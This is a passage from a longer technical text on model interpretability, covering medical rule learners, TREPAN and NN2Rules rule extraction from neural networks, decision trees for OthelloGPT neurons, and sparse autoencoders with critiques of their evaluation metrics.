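All these rules and lists were the models themselves, so they showed exactly what the program computed. A doctor who approved a rule could still be wrong about whether it was right for patients. With an explanation of a neural network, such as a plausible label for one of its features, a reader can also be wrong about what the network computes.

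Whether a rule seems plausible and whether the data support it are separate questions, so there are four combinations:

| | The data support the rule | The data do not support the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Few mistakes in recalling an address suggest a healthy memory | A threshold that makes medical sense but arose by chance from a handful of records |
| Implausible | Asthma lowers the risk of dying of pneumonia | Not knowing the date suggests a healthy memory |

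Doctors sometimes accept the rules that would pass accuracy tests on enough new patients and reject the ones that would fail. In the dementia study, removing the implausible conditions left accuracy unchanged.

Approval doesn't protect against a plausible rule that lacks support, because nobody feels a need to check it. A later study by Kononenko and colleagues comes close to being an example. Kirlian photography records the glow around a fingertip in a strong electric field, and some practitioners of complementary medicine use a map that assigns each sector of this glow to an organ. The researchers photographed the fingertips of 105 people and used C4.5 to separate those with throat problems from those who reported no health problems. The trees misclassified 14.5% of cases. The question at the top usually concerned one of the two sectors, out of 75, that the map assigns to the throat. The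 map assigns the other two most important sectors to the jaw, which conventional medicine connects with the throat, and the kidney, which traditional Chinese medicine connects with it.

Kononenko took this as a sign that the map makes sense. The throat sector is fair evidence for it, since the map singles out that sector in advance. But if a match with either system of medicine is enough, many other sectors would also have counted as confirmation. A doctor who regards the map as meaningless would have found the same trees implausible, so the judgement depended on what the reader already believed.

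The records supported the asthma rule, but it was unsafe to act on, so neither a doctor's approval nor the data could settle whether to use it. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the same model is correct for a health insurer, who needs to predict deaths under the care patients actually get. The model needs repair before doctors use it to decide on that care.

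If the researchers had constrained the rule learner so that a lung disease could never lower the predicted risk, the program would have skipped the asthma rule and produced a sensible-looking list. Nobody would have asked why asthma patients survived, or had this reason to distrust the network. The effect of the extra care would still have been in the records, and the program could have learned that effect through heart disease or chest pain, which the constraint did not cover.

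The asthma rule is a counterexample to Fürnkranz and colleagues' argument that a model that conflicts with what a user knows will have little practical value to that user. The rule was useless as a guide to treatment, but it was very useful to the researchers because its conflict with medical knowledge led them to look into how the hospitals had treated these patients. Monotonicity constraints can still help after someone has read the model. For example, Caruana uses one to repair the pneumonia model's predictions for patients over 100.

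### Reasons to ask doctors anyway

The asthma rule served as a warning only because its readers knew enough medicine to find it strange. Medical knowledge can also expose faults that don't show up in accuracy scores. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of neural networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The networks were highly accurate, but many relied on text printed on the image, the edges of the picture or the position of the patient's shoulders. A radiologist would know that printed text is not a symptom, and that a network relying on it could fail at a hospital that labels its images differently. Grote adds that a clinician who cannot tell whether a model's reasons fit medical knowledge will not know when to overrule it.

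*An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference* tested explanations of a belief network, a program that links diseases and findings through probabilities. People who received the explanations diagnosed more accurately than a control group and were more critical of the network. In the apartment study, by contrast, people who saw a model's weights were less likely to correct its errors, so showing people how a model works does not reliably make them better judges of it.

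Expert knowledge is most valuable when there are few records to learn from. In *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich argue that a program with little data needs more expert knowledge to narrow down the models it might choose. Zelič, Kononenko and colleagues had too few records to reliably diagnose every sports injury they wanted to cover, so they added rules written by experts. When there are few patients, a rule's condition that contradicts medical knowledge is more likely to have arisen by chance, and a doctor who removes it will usually be right.

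A rule cannot help patients if doctors refuse to follow it. Kononenko writes that a physician who gets an unexpected suggestion will not seriously consider it without an explanation. He thinks doctors would accept an unexplained model only if it were far more accurate than every other model and the doctors themselves, which he considers highly improbable. The neurologists' ratings were therefore important, although they did not test whether the rules were true. Choosing the constrained rules, which doctors were more willing to follow, did not reduce accuracy.

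Pazzani and colleagues recognized that FOCL had a drawback, because it rejected any condition that broke a constraint, no matter how strongly the data supported it. They planned a softer version that would allow such a condition if no acceptable one were informative enough. A program could also enforce the constraints strictly and list the rejected conditions, with the number of patients behind each. A doctor could then dismiss conditions based on only a few patients and ask what had happened to the patients when there were hundreds.

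## Decision trees extracted from neural networks

The pneumonia project gave up its most accurate model, a neural network, because nobody could read it. In the same decade, Craven and Shavlik developed TREPAN, a program that builds a readable decision tree to imitate a trained network. The network still makes the decisions, and people read the tree to learn how it makes them, though even a clear tree may describe the network incorrectly.

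### How TREPAN builds its tree

TREPAN starts from a trained network and the examples used to train it. It replaces the correct answer to each example with the network's answer, so the tree learns to copy the network, including its mistakes. Then it grows the tree from the top down, as C4.5 does.

Like the program in the dementia study, C4.5 has few examples left when it chooses its last questions, but TREPAN can invent more. To invent a loan applicant, for example, it draws a value for each fact according to how often that value occurs in the training examples, while keeping to the conditions on the path to the node. It then runs the network on the applicant and records the answer. Craven and Shavlik made TREPAN consider at least 1,000 examples, real and invented, before it chose any question.

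TREPAN draws each feature's value separately when it invents examples, so it might produce a 19-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job. In his thesis, Craven compared TREPAN with a version that used only the training examples. The invented examples clearly helped on three of six datasets. On records of telephone faults, where many features depend on one another, the version without them produced trees that agreed with the networks considerably more often.

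Unlike C4.5, TREPAN uses questions of the form "do at least m of these n conditions hold?", such as whether a patient has at least two of three symptoms. This form suits neural networks, whose units add up evidence. For example, Craven's small unit with five inputs needed three separate rules, but it needs only one in this form: input one is "yes" and at least two of the other conditions hold (input two is "yes", input three is "yes", input five is "no"). To find such a question, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others, either raising m or leaving it unchanged, as long as each addition makes the question more informative.

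TREPAN next expands the node with the most room for improvement, calculated as the share of cases that reach the node times the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. Suppose 40% of applicants reach one node, where the tree disagrees with the network on 5% of them, and 10% reach another, where it disagrees on 30%. The scores are 0.02 and 0.03, so TREPAN expands the second node first. It turns a node into a leaf once there is enough evidence that the network gives the same answer for at least 95% of the cases there. It stops growing the tree at 15 questions, a limit the user can change.

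### Results on four datasets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognizing promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene), recognizing protein-coding DNA, and identifying the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. They measured accuracy and fidelity on examples that had not been used to train the networks or build the trees.

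| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy of C4.5's tree | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Fidelity of TREPAN's tree | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Questions, TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Questions, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
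| Conditions, TREPAN | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |
| Conditions, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data, and the difference was statistically significant on every problem except promoters. Learning from a network can apparently make a tree more accurate, probably because the network can label as many examples as TREPAN needs.

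The evidence that people could understand these trees is much weaker. Craven and Shavlik wrote that comprehensibility is "problematic to measure" and instead counted the questions in each tree and the conditions in those questions. TREPAN's trees had fewer questions on all four problems but more conditions on three of them. When Craven repeated the experiment with a higher size limit and other changed settings, the promoter trees had about 12 questions containing 106 conditions, roughly nine per question, while C4.5's trees had seven questions with one condition each. He argued that TREPAN's trees were generally as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but no reader tried to use either kind.

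### What a fidelity score hides

A tree with 95% fidelity on 10,000 cases disagrees with the network on 500 of them, and the score doesn't show which 500. If a network that screens card payments flags 500 out of 10,000 as fraud, a tree with a single leaf that answers "not fraud" has 95% fidelity, but it explains none of the fraud flags, which are the decisions people would want explained. TREPAN's rule for making leaves allows similar omissions. If the network treats 3% of the cases at a node differently from the rest, TREPAN may well turn the node into a leaf and lose the exception.

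In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) measured fidelity separately on the network's errors, because people often want an explanation when a network has made a mistake. They trained small networks on four public datasets and imitated each one with a simplified TREPAN that generates no new examples. One network classified cars as acceptable or not from their price and technical features. The tree matched its output on 95.1% of all test cases but on only 38.5% of the cases the network got wrong.

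The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 346 cars, of which the network misclassified 13. The tree disagreed with the network on 17 cars, including 8 of those 13, and because there were only two classes, it must have classified those 8 correctly. An engineer who read the tree to learn why the network made its errors would be studying a model that gets most of those cars right. Fidelity was lower on the network's errors in all four datasets, though the gap was smaller in the other three and 13 errors is a small sample.

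In other cases the disagreements between tree and network hardly matter. Robert Crites and Andrew Barto trained a network to control four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, and it performed better than the best hand-designed methods. From this network Craven extracted a four-question tree that decides whether a lift should stop at a floor or continue. The tree agreed with the network on about 90% of decisions. The network estimates how well each action will turn out, and nearly all the disagreements occurred where its two estimates were almost equal. Craven suggested giving the tree a third answer, "either", for such cases.

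A network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark gave a similar result. TREPAN's tree agreed with it on only about 80% of days, but trading on the tree's predictions would have earned nearly the same profit over the 216 test days. The tree missed many small movements around zero but captured the large ones. In both examples, Craven could tell that the disagreements were minor because he looked at the network's numerical estimates as well as its final answers.

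### Reading rules from the weights

TREPAN uses only a network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model that can be run on chosen inputs. Craven applied it to ensembles of 20 networks that classified telephone faults by voting, and its trees gave the same classification as the ensembles in 89.3% of cases. Other methods derive rules from the weights. They write rules for when each hidden unit is active, write rules for the output in terms of the hidden units, and then combine the two sets.

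The weights can greatly reduce the number of rules to search. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a rule can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each input, which makes 3^20 possible rules, or about 3.5 billion. But if an input has a positive weight, a "no" on that input can never help to activate the unit. The sign of each weight therefore rules out one of the three options, which leaves 2^20 rules, or about a million.

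Craven listed several weaknesses of the methods of his time that extracted rules from a network's weights. Most of these methods treated each unit as either on or off, although units in trained networks often take values in between. They also described every hidden unit, so the rule set grew with the network even if a larger network computed nothing more complicated. And since one concept is often spread over many units, a correct rule for a single unit might mean nothing to a reader.

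Modern networks mostly use units called ReLUs, which pass on their total if it is positive and output zero otherwise. We can get exact rules from these networks without approximating the units as on or off. Once we know which units have positive totals, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs. A tree can therefore test whether each unit's total is above zero, one unit at a time, and then test whether the final sum is. Caglar Aytekin pointed out in 2022 that any network of piecewise-linear units, such as ReLUs, has an equivalent tree.

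The networks that Lal and Mithal trained had nine hidden units, so the equivalent tree has ten questions on each path and up to 1,023 in total. Its fidelity is 100%, but each question requires arithmetic, such as checking whether 4 × red + 1 × yellow + 1 × small + 2 × medium + 2 × big is greater than 5. Questions about units in the second layer also have different weights on different branches. Each additional hidden unit can double the number of paths. With 100 hidden units there could be 2^100 paths, a 31-digit number, although many of them would be impossible for any input to follow.

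### Exact rules in plain words

Lal and Mithal wanted exact rules with plain conditions, such as "the colour is red". Their program, NN2Rules, accepts only inputs with a fixed list of possible values. For each unit in the first layer, it finds the combinations of values that make the total positive and those that do not. It then carries these rules forward layer by layer, combining them and noting which weighted sum applies under each. At the end it keeps the combinations for which the network answers "yes". These are the results for the four networks, which all had the same nine hidden units:

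| Dataset | Possible inputs | Exact rules | Rules after trimming | Fidelity after trimming | Fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Use of contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Acceptable cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The income network has 277 weights and biases, but describing exactly when it outputs "yes" takes 12,802 rules. Giving every distinct high earner in the training data their own rule would take only 1,793. A person can understand any one of the network's rules and check it against the network, but probably nobody could read them all and say what kind of person the network predicts will earn a high income.

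Part of this length comes from the method. To make combining rules faster, NN2Rules always lists conditions in the same order, so a rule that includes the sixth fact must also specify values for the first five. In the income data, each of those five has three possible values, so a pattern that depends only on the sixth fact could appear as 243 rules. Lal and Mithal acknowledge this fragmentation and leave fixing it to future work.

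They also dropped every rule that fitted no training example, and concluded that users can safely shorten the lists this way. The income result supports that conclusion, but the nursery result does not, at least for someone who wants to understand the network's errors. Dropping 38 of the 280 nursery rules lowered overall fidelity by only 1.5 percentage points, but the shorter list reproduced just over half of the errors. The dropped rules covered inputs unlike any in the training data, where a network is more likely to make errors.

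### Same answers, different steps

Like the three rules for Craven's unit, a rule list with perfect fidelity leaves out how the network computes its output. Lal and Mithal illustrate their method with a tiny network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe. The exact rules are that medium and big red tomatoes are ripe and all others are unripe. Working through the weights for all six combinations of colour and size shows that both of the network's hidden units output 1 for a ripe tomato and 0 for any other. The output unit adds the two values, subtracts 1 and classifies the tomato as ripe if the result is not negative.

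If we subtract 0.5 instead of 1, the answers stay the same, even when we disable one of the two hidden units, because the other is enough. A network with only one of these units and the same output rule gives the same six answers, so the same rules describe it perfectly, but disabling its hidden unit makes it classify every tomato as unripe. A researcher therefore cannot predict from the rules what will happen if part of the network fails or changes, and has to intervene inside the network to find out.

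### When a small tree exists

A better program might find shorter rules than NN2Rules, but some functions have no small tree. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) measured a tree's size by its depth, the number of questions on its longest path. They proved that only three situations are possible when the tree's questions all come from a suitably simple family.

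A network might approve applicants whose income and savings fall inside a circle on a chart. If the tree can ask only about income, then for some groups of applicants no tree of any depth comes close to the network. If it can compare any weighted sum of income and savings with a threshold, each question draws a straight line on the chart, and enough lines can approximate the circle to any accuracy. But the tree needs more lines as more applicants crowd near the edge, so the required accuracy alone doesn't limit the number of lines. If no applicants fall in a narrow band just outside the circle, a fixed number of lines separates the approved from the refused, however the applicants are distributed. Bressan and colleagues proved that if the required accuracy alone limits the depth, whatever the distribution of applicants, then one fixed depth is enough for every level of accuracy.

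A tree of fixed depth may still be too large to read. All four of Lal and Mithal's networks fall in the favourable case, because their inputs have finitely many combinations and a tree that tests every input is always exact. So does the income network, even though it has 12,802 rules. The theory also does not cover how a program would find a shallow tree where one exists.

### Trees for single neurons in an Othello network

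Recent work has used trees to describe a network's internal parts instead of its answers. OthelloGPT is a network built like a language model, with 25 million weights and biases, trained on sequences of random legal moves in the board game Othello. A player may put a piece on an empty square only if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. Nobody gave the network this rule, but it predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy. Earlier researchers found that weighted sums of its internal activity reveal what is on each square.

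Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained a separate tree to predict the activity of each neuron (hidden unit). The trees could use 320 yes-or-no facts about the game: whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's, where the last move was played, and which pieces it flipped. No path through a tree had more than four questions, so each tree had at most 15 questions in total. For example, a neuron might be active when a certain corner is empty, the next square on the diagonal holds an opponent's piece, and the one after it holds the current player's piece, which makes the corner a legal move.

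The researchers scored each tree by R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activity that the tree predicts. In layer 5, 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%) had trees with an R² above 0.7, which can still leave almost 30% of the variation unexplained. Trees did better than both weighted sums of a few facts and RIPPER, an older program that learns rules.

Singh and colleagues then tested whether the neurons do what their trees describe. They took neurons that had good trees and replaced their activity with the trees' predictions. This is a small-scale version of the replacement networks that researchers use to trace circuits in language models. The network still predicted legal moves well, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the same neurons or fixed each at its average activity. The trees had therefore captured much of what these neurons contribute to the network's predictions.

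A second test was more specific. For each of the 60 squares that players can move to, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They used the trees to find the neurons that respond to one pattern, set those neurons to zero, and measured how far the network's probability for the move fell. If the trees are right, the probability should fall much more when the move is legal because of that pattern than when it is legal only because of the other, which served as a control.

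| Effect of switching the neurons off | Chosen pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability, 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Move kept less than 10% of its probability, 60 squares | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Move kept less than 1% of its probability, 60 squares | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Move kept less than 10% of its probability, 48 squares | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Move kept less than 1% of its probability, 48 squares | 7.7% | 0.8% |

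The effect was larger for the chosen pattern than for the control on every measure, which is evidence that these neurons help detect the pattern. How much larger depends on the measure and on which squares are included. Singh and colleagues summarize the difference as roughly 5- to 10-fold, but this excludes the 12 squares around the centre, where they had found weaker results. Over all 60 squares, the average fall was less than twice as large as for the control, and the share of moves that lost nearly all their probability was about four times as large.

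Even on the 48 favourable squares, about two-thirds of the moves kept more than 10% of their probability. The authors conclude that other parts of the network must also support these moves. They add that four questions cannot capture a rule with five conditions, and that a tree for one neuron misses anything that several neurons compute together. The 913 trees in layer 5 can contain up to 13,695 questions in total, so a reader could understand each tree and still not know how the layer as a whole produces its moves.

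Like Shapiro with his chess endgames, Singh and colleagues also had the advantage of being able to list the relevant facts before any program learned a tree. The rules of Othello cover nearly everything that might matter for a legal move. No such list exists for a language model, so researchers have to find out which concepts the network uses before they can write rules about them.

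## Sparse autoencoders and readable features

To find out which concepts a language model uses, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's internal activity. Another program then labels each of the SAE's features in words. An engineer can read these labels one by one, much as a doctor can read the rules in a rule set.

The idea behind sparse autoencoders is older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to research on sparse coding, in which a few active elements can represent any one signal, even when there are very many to choose from. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field used this principle to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images.

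### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, x. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more concepts than the list has numbers, with a direction for each concept. This works only if few concepts are present at once.

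An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns x into a list of feature values, z, and the decoder turns z into a copy of x, written x̂:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are biases. The function f is often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the copy. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, which training minimizes on average over many tokens:

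‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature values multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy.

Take the units A and B from the earlier loan network, where owning a home adds 1 to both, and being a student adds 1 to A and subtracts 1 from B. Suppose that having a guarantor subtracts 1 from A, so two units now carry three facts. An SAE with three features could calculate (A + B)/2 for home ownership, (A − B)/2 for being a student and −A for having a guarantor, and set negative results to zero. Its decoder multiplies the directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0) by the three values and adds them up. With λ = 0.1, this gives:

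| Applicant | Activity (A, B) | Home, student, guarantor | Copy | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-owner | (1, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Student | (1, −1) | 0, 1, 0 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Has a guarantor | (−1, 0) | 0, 0, 1 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Home-owner and student | (2, 0) | 1, 1, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.20 |
| Home-owner with a guarantor | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0, 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.55 |

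The SAE recovers each fact correctly when it occurs alone, even though there are more facts than units. In the last row, the effects of the home and the guarantor partly cancel, so the SAE gives the home at half strength and misses the guarantor. Such interference is rare only if few facts occur together.

The loss also doesn't reward separating facts that always occur together. If every student owned a home and every home-owner was a student, the activity for these people would always be (2, 0). One feature with that direction and a value of 1 would reconstruct it perfectly with a penalty of 0.1 instead of 0.2, so the engineer would get one feature for two concepts. SAEs normally fix the length of each direction at 1, which changes these figures, but the merged feature still has the lower penalty.

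Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and point out that the penalty also shrinks the values of features that should be active. Newer types of SAE control sparsity differently. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values at each token, BatchTopK keeps a fixed total across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

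### A short reading from a long dictionary

Suppose an SAE has 16,000 features, of which 50 are active at a given token. An engineer can read 50 labels in a few minutes. At 15 words each, the labels for the whole dictionary of features would total 240,000 words, longer than most novels. Like the length of a path in the million-question tree, the number of active features is a poor guide to whether anyone could say what the layer represents in general.

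Even if an SAE has only 50 active features per token, using one for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B produces 26,000 active features for a 20-token sentence. A decision tree's path also ends in the tree's answer, whereas a list of active features describes the activity at one point inside the network. The engineer still has to find out how later layers use those features, for instance by tracing circuits with attribution graphs.

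Features can have hidden conditions too, like the rules in a rule list. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an SAE with one feature for words that start with the letter L and another for the token "lion". The specific feature may prevent the general one from being active at "lion". The condition for the general feature is then "starts with L, and no narrower feature has suppressed this one", but its label includes only the first half. Because of this effect, called absorption, an inactive feature does not show that the concept is absent.

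### Where the labels come from

Tens of thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so researchers have a language model do it. Korznikov and colleagues collect up to 15 passages in which a feature is most strongly active and ask a model for a label describing what they have in common, such as "math expressions". They then take 50 other passages in which the feature is active, strongly or weakly, and 50 random ones in which it is not. A second model, given only the label, guesses whether the feature is active in each passage. The label's score is the share of correct guesses, so blind guessing would score about 0.5. A label that fits only the strongest examples will lose points on the weakly active passages.

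The score is a kind of fidelity, with the label standing in for the feature, and it has some of the same weaknesses. One label in Paulo and Belrose, "Percent symbols marking numerical values representing proportions or rates", scores 0.95, but the average over all the features of two SAEs was 0.72, and a quarter scored below 0.62. Random passages are also an easy test. If a feature is active only at the word "plaintiff" but gets the label "legal terms", the label would still score well, because random passages rarely contain legal terms. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend near misses as counterexamples, which here would be legal passages that do not mention a plaintiff.

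Testing labels on equal numbers of active and inactive passages also makes them look better than they are. Suppose that guesses based on a label are right for 90% of each kind, and that the feature is active in one passage in 1,000. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the guesses would correctly identify 90 of the 100 active ones but would also wrongly mark 9,990 inactive ones as active. About 99% of the passages marked active would therefore be inactive.

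Some labels for a feature describe when it is active, and others describe its effect on the model's output. The two descriptions can differ, and neither shows that the model relies on the feature during normal operation.

### Do better scores bring better results?

For years, researchers compared SAEs mainly by how few features were active and how good the copy was. Both are easy to calculate during training, as the number of rules is for a rule learner. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues put these measures to the test in *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of eight evaluations that they applied to hundreds of SAEs:

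| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How well the language model still predicts the next token when the SAE's copy replaces the original activity |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features are enough to detect a given concept |
| Absorption | Whether other features take over part of a concept |
| Automated interpretability | Whether labels predict when features are active |
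| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few features removes a misleading cue and keeps the intended one |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off the features for one class leaves other classes alone |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one fact about a thing and leaves its other facts alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of one subject without harming the rest |

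In one comparison of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), gains on the usual measures, sparsity and reconstruction, did not reliably bring better practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries so that a small set of features has to reconstruct the activations on its own, did slightly worse than other types on these measures. But they were much better at separating concepts, and their lead grew with the size of the SAE. A researcher who chose by sparsity and reconstruction would have rejected them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) warns that when a score ranks SAEs badly, researchers put their effort into changes that only look like improvements and miss real ones.

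Korznikov and colleagues tested more directly whether a sparse, accurate copy is made of the right features. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, with 20 active at a time on average, and gave each SAE the same number of features and a target of 20 active ones. They counted a known feature as found if some SAE feature pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When all features were equally common, three of four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variation in the activity. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 known features, while TopK found 99.9%.

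In real text some concepts are far more common than others, so the researchers also varied how often each feature occurred. All four types then explained 71% of the variation, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. These tests favoured the SAEs, since nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active at once. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount another artificial test, in which TopK found 98.4% of the known features when it could use 20 at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50.

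An SAE can therefore have exactly the right number of active features and still have the wrong ones.

### SAE features against simple probes

A company that wants to detect customer messages that threaten legal action could look for an SAE feature with a suitable label, or collect labelled examples and train a linear probe. The probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, with learned weights, and compares it with a threshold. In the loan network, A + B is a perfect probe for home ownership as long as no applicant has a guarantor. Training a probe requires labelled examples of one concept, while training an SAE requires hundreds of millions of tokens.

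*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on a large collection of classification tasks. The comparison depended partly on how a probe combines the tokens of a text. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that SAE probes seemed to have an advantage when they used all the tokens, but that it shrank once ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to weigh most. Another group had found that SAE features beat ordinary probes, but those ordinary probes used only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues do not think this explains the whole disagreement, because both groups tried several ways of combining tokens.

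Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also compared SAEs with linear probes in 2025, and Korznikov and colleagues list the Smith report among the negative results on practical tasks. Simple methods are also strong competitors for changing a model's behaviour. The CLaS-Bench benchmark measures how well researchers can make a model answer in a chosen language by editing its activity. One simple method subtracts the average activity for one group of texts from the average for another and adds the difference to the model's activity. It scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 when applied to SAE features. The two results come from different layers of the model, so the gap may not be due to the SAE alone.

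These tests all start from a concept someone has already named. They show that an SAE is rarely the best tool for such a concept, but they do not measure how well it finds concepts nobody had thought of.

### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

A feature and its label could both reflect something other than what the network has learned. One way to check is to apply the same procedure to an untrained network.

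In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on copies of them with random weights. As a further control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of its usual representation of each token, with new noise every time the token occurred. For each SAE, they had a large language model label 100 features and test the labels.

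In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Several reconstruction measures were also similar for random and trained networks. The labels scored close to chance for the noise control. But in the smallest models, random networks produced lower scores. In earlier work on chess-playing models, SAEs also extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

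Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks score well on feature labels because text is sparse. A word such as "serendipitous" appears only rarely, and a random network responds to it in much the same way each time, so an SAE can devote a feature to it and a language model can easily label that feature. The label may be correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues support this by measuring how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, whereas features in random networks tend to respond to one or a few tokens and do not become more general from layer to layer. The average label score does not measure this difference.

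Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE. In one version the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values, and in another the encoder's weights do. In a third, the soft-frozen version, each direction may move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. They compared all three with ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the share of variation explained for JumpReLU SAEs and the RAVEL editing score for BatchTopK SAEs:

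| Version | Variation explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Random directions | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |

The editing test takes a statement such as "Paris is in France", copies some feature values from "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Labels for the soft-frozen version scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. On a test of whether a single feature can detect a concept, random directions did as well as trained ones, at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance.

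Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this holds mainly for the soft-frozen version, which is not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in new, learned components. The versions with truly random parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. The label scores and the detection test are therefore the weakest evidence that an SAE has learned something, and reconstruction and editing are somewhat better evidence. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

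### Same data, different features

If an SAE recovers the features a network really uses, a second SAE trained on the same activity should recover them too. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They then used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

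SAEs with about 32,000 features shared 42% of them when trained on a small Pythia model. SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% when trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. It was greater for SAEs with the older ReLU and sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found over 90% overlap for small SAEs on GPT-2.

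Features that several SAEs shared had better labels on average, but many unshared features were also readable. One, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a label score of 0.865 but no real counterpart in the other SAE. Reading the labels of either SAE would give no reason to suspect that most of its features depended on its starting weights. Murphy and Pazzani had met a similar problem with decision trees, because many different trees fitted the same examples.

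Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that most scores do not reveal this. They compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the full-data level after 25 million tokens, and SAEs trained on fewer tokens often had better label scores. But for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features closely matched those of the full-data SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million.

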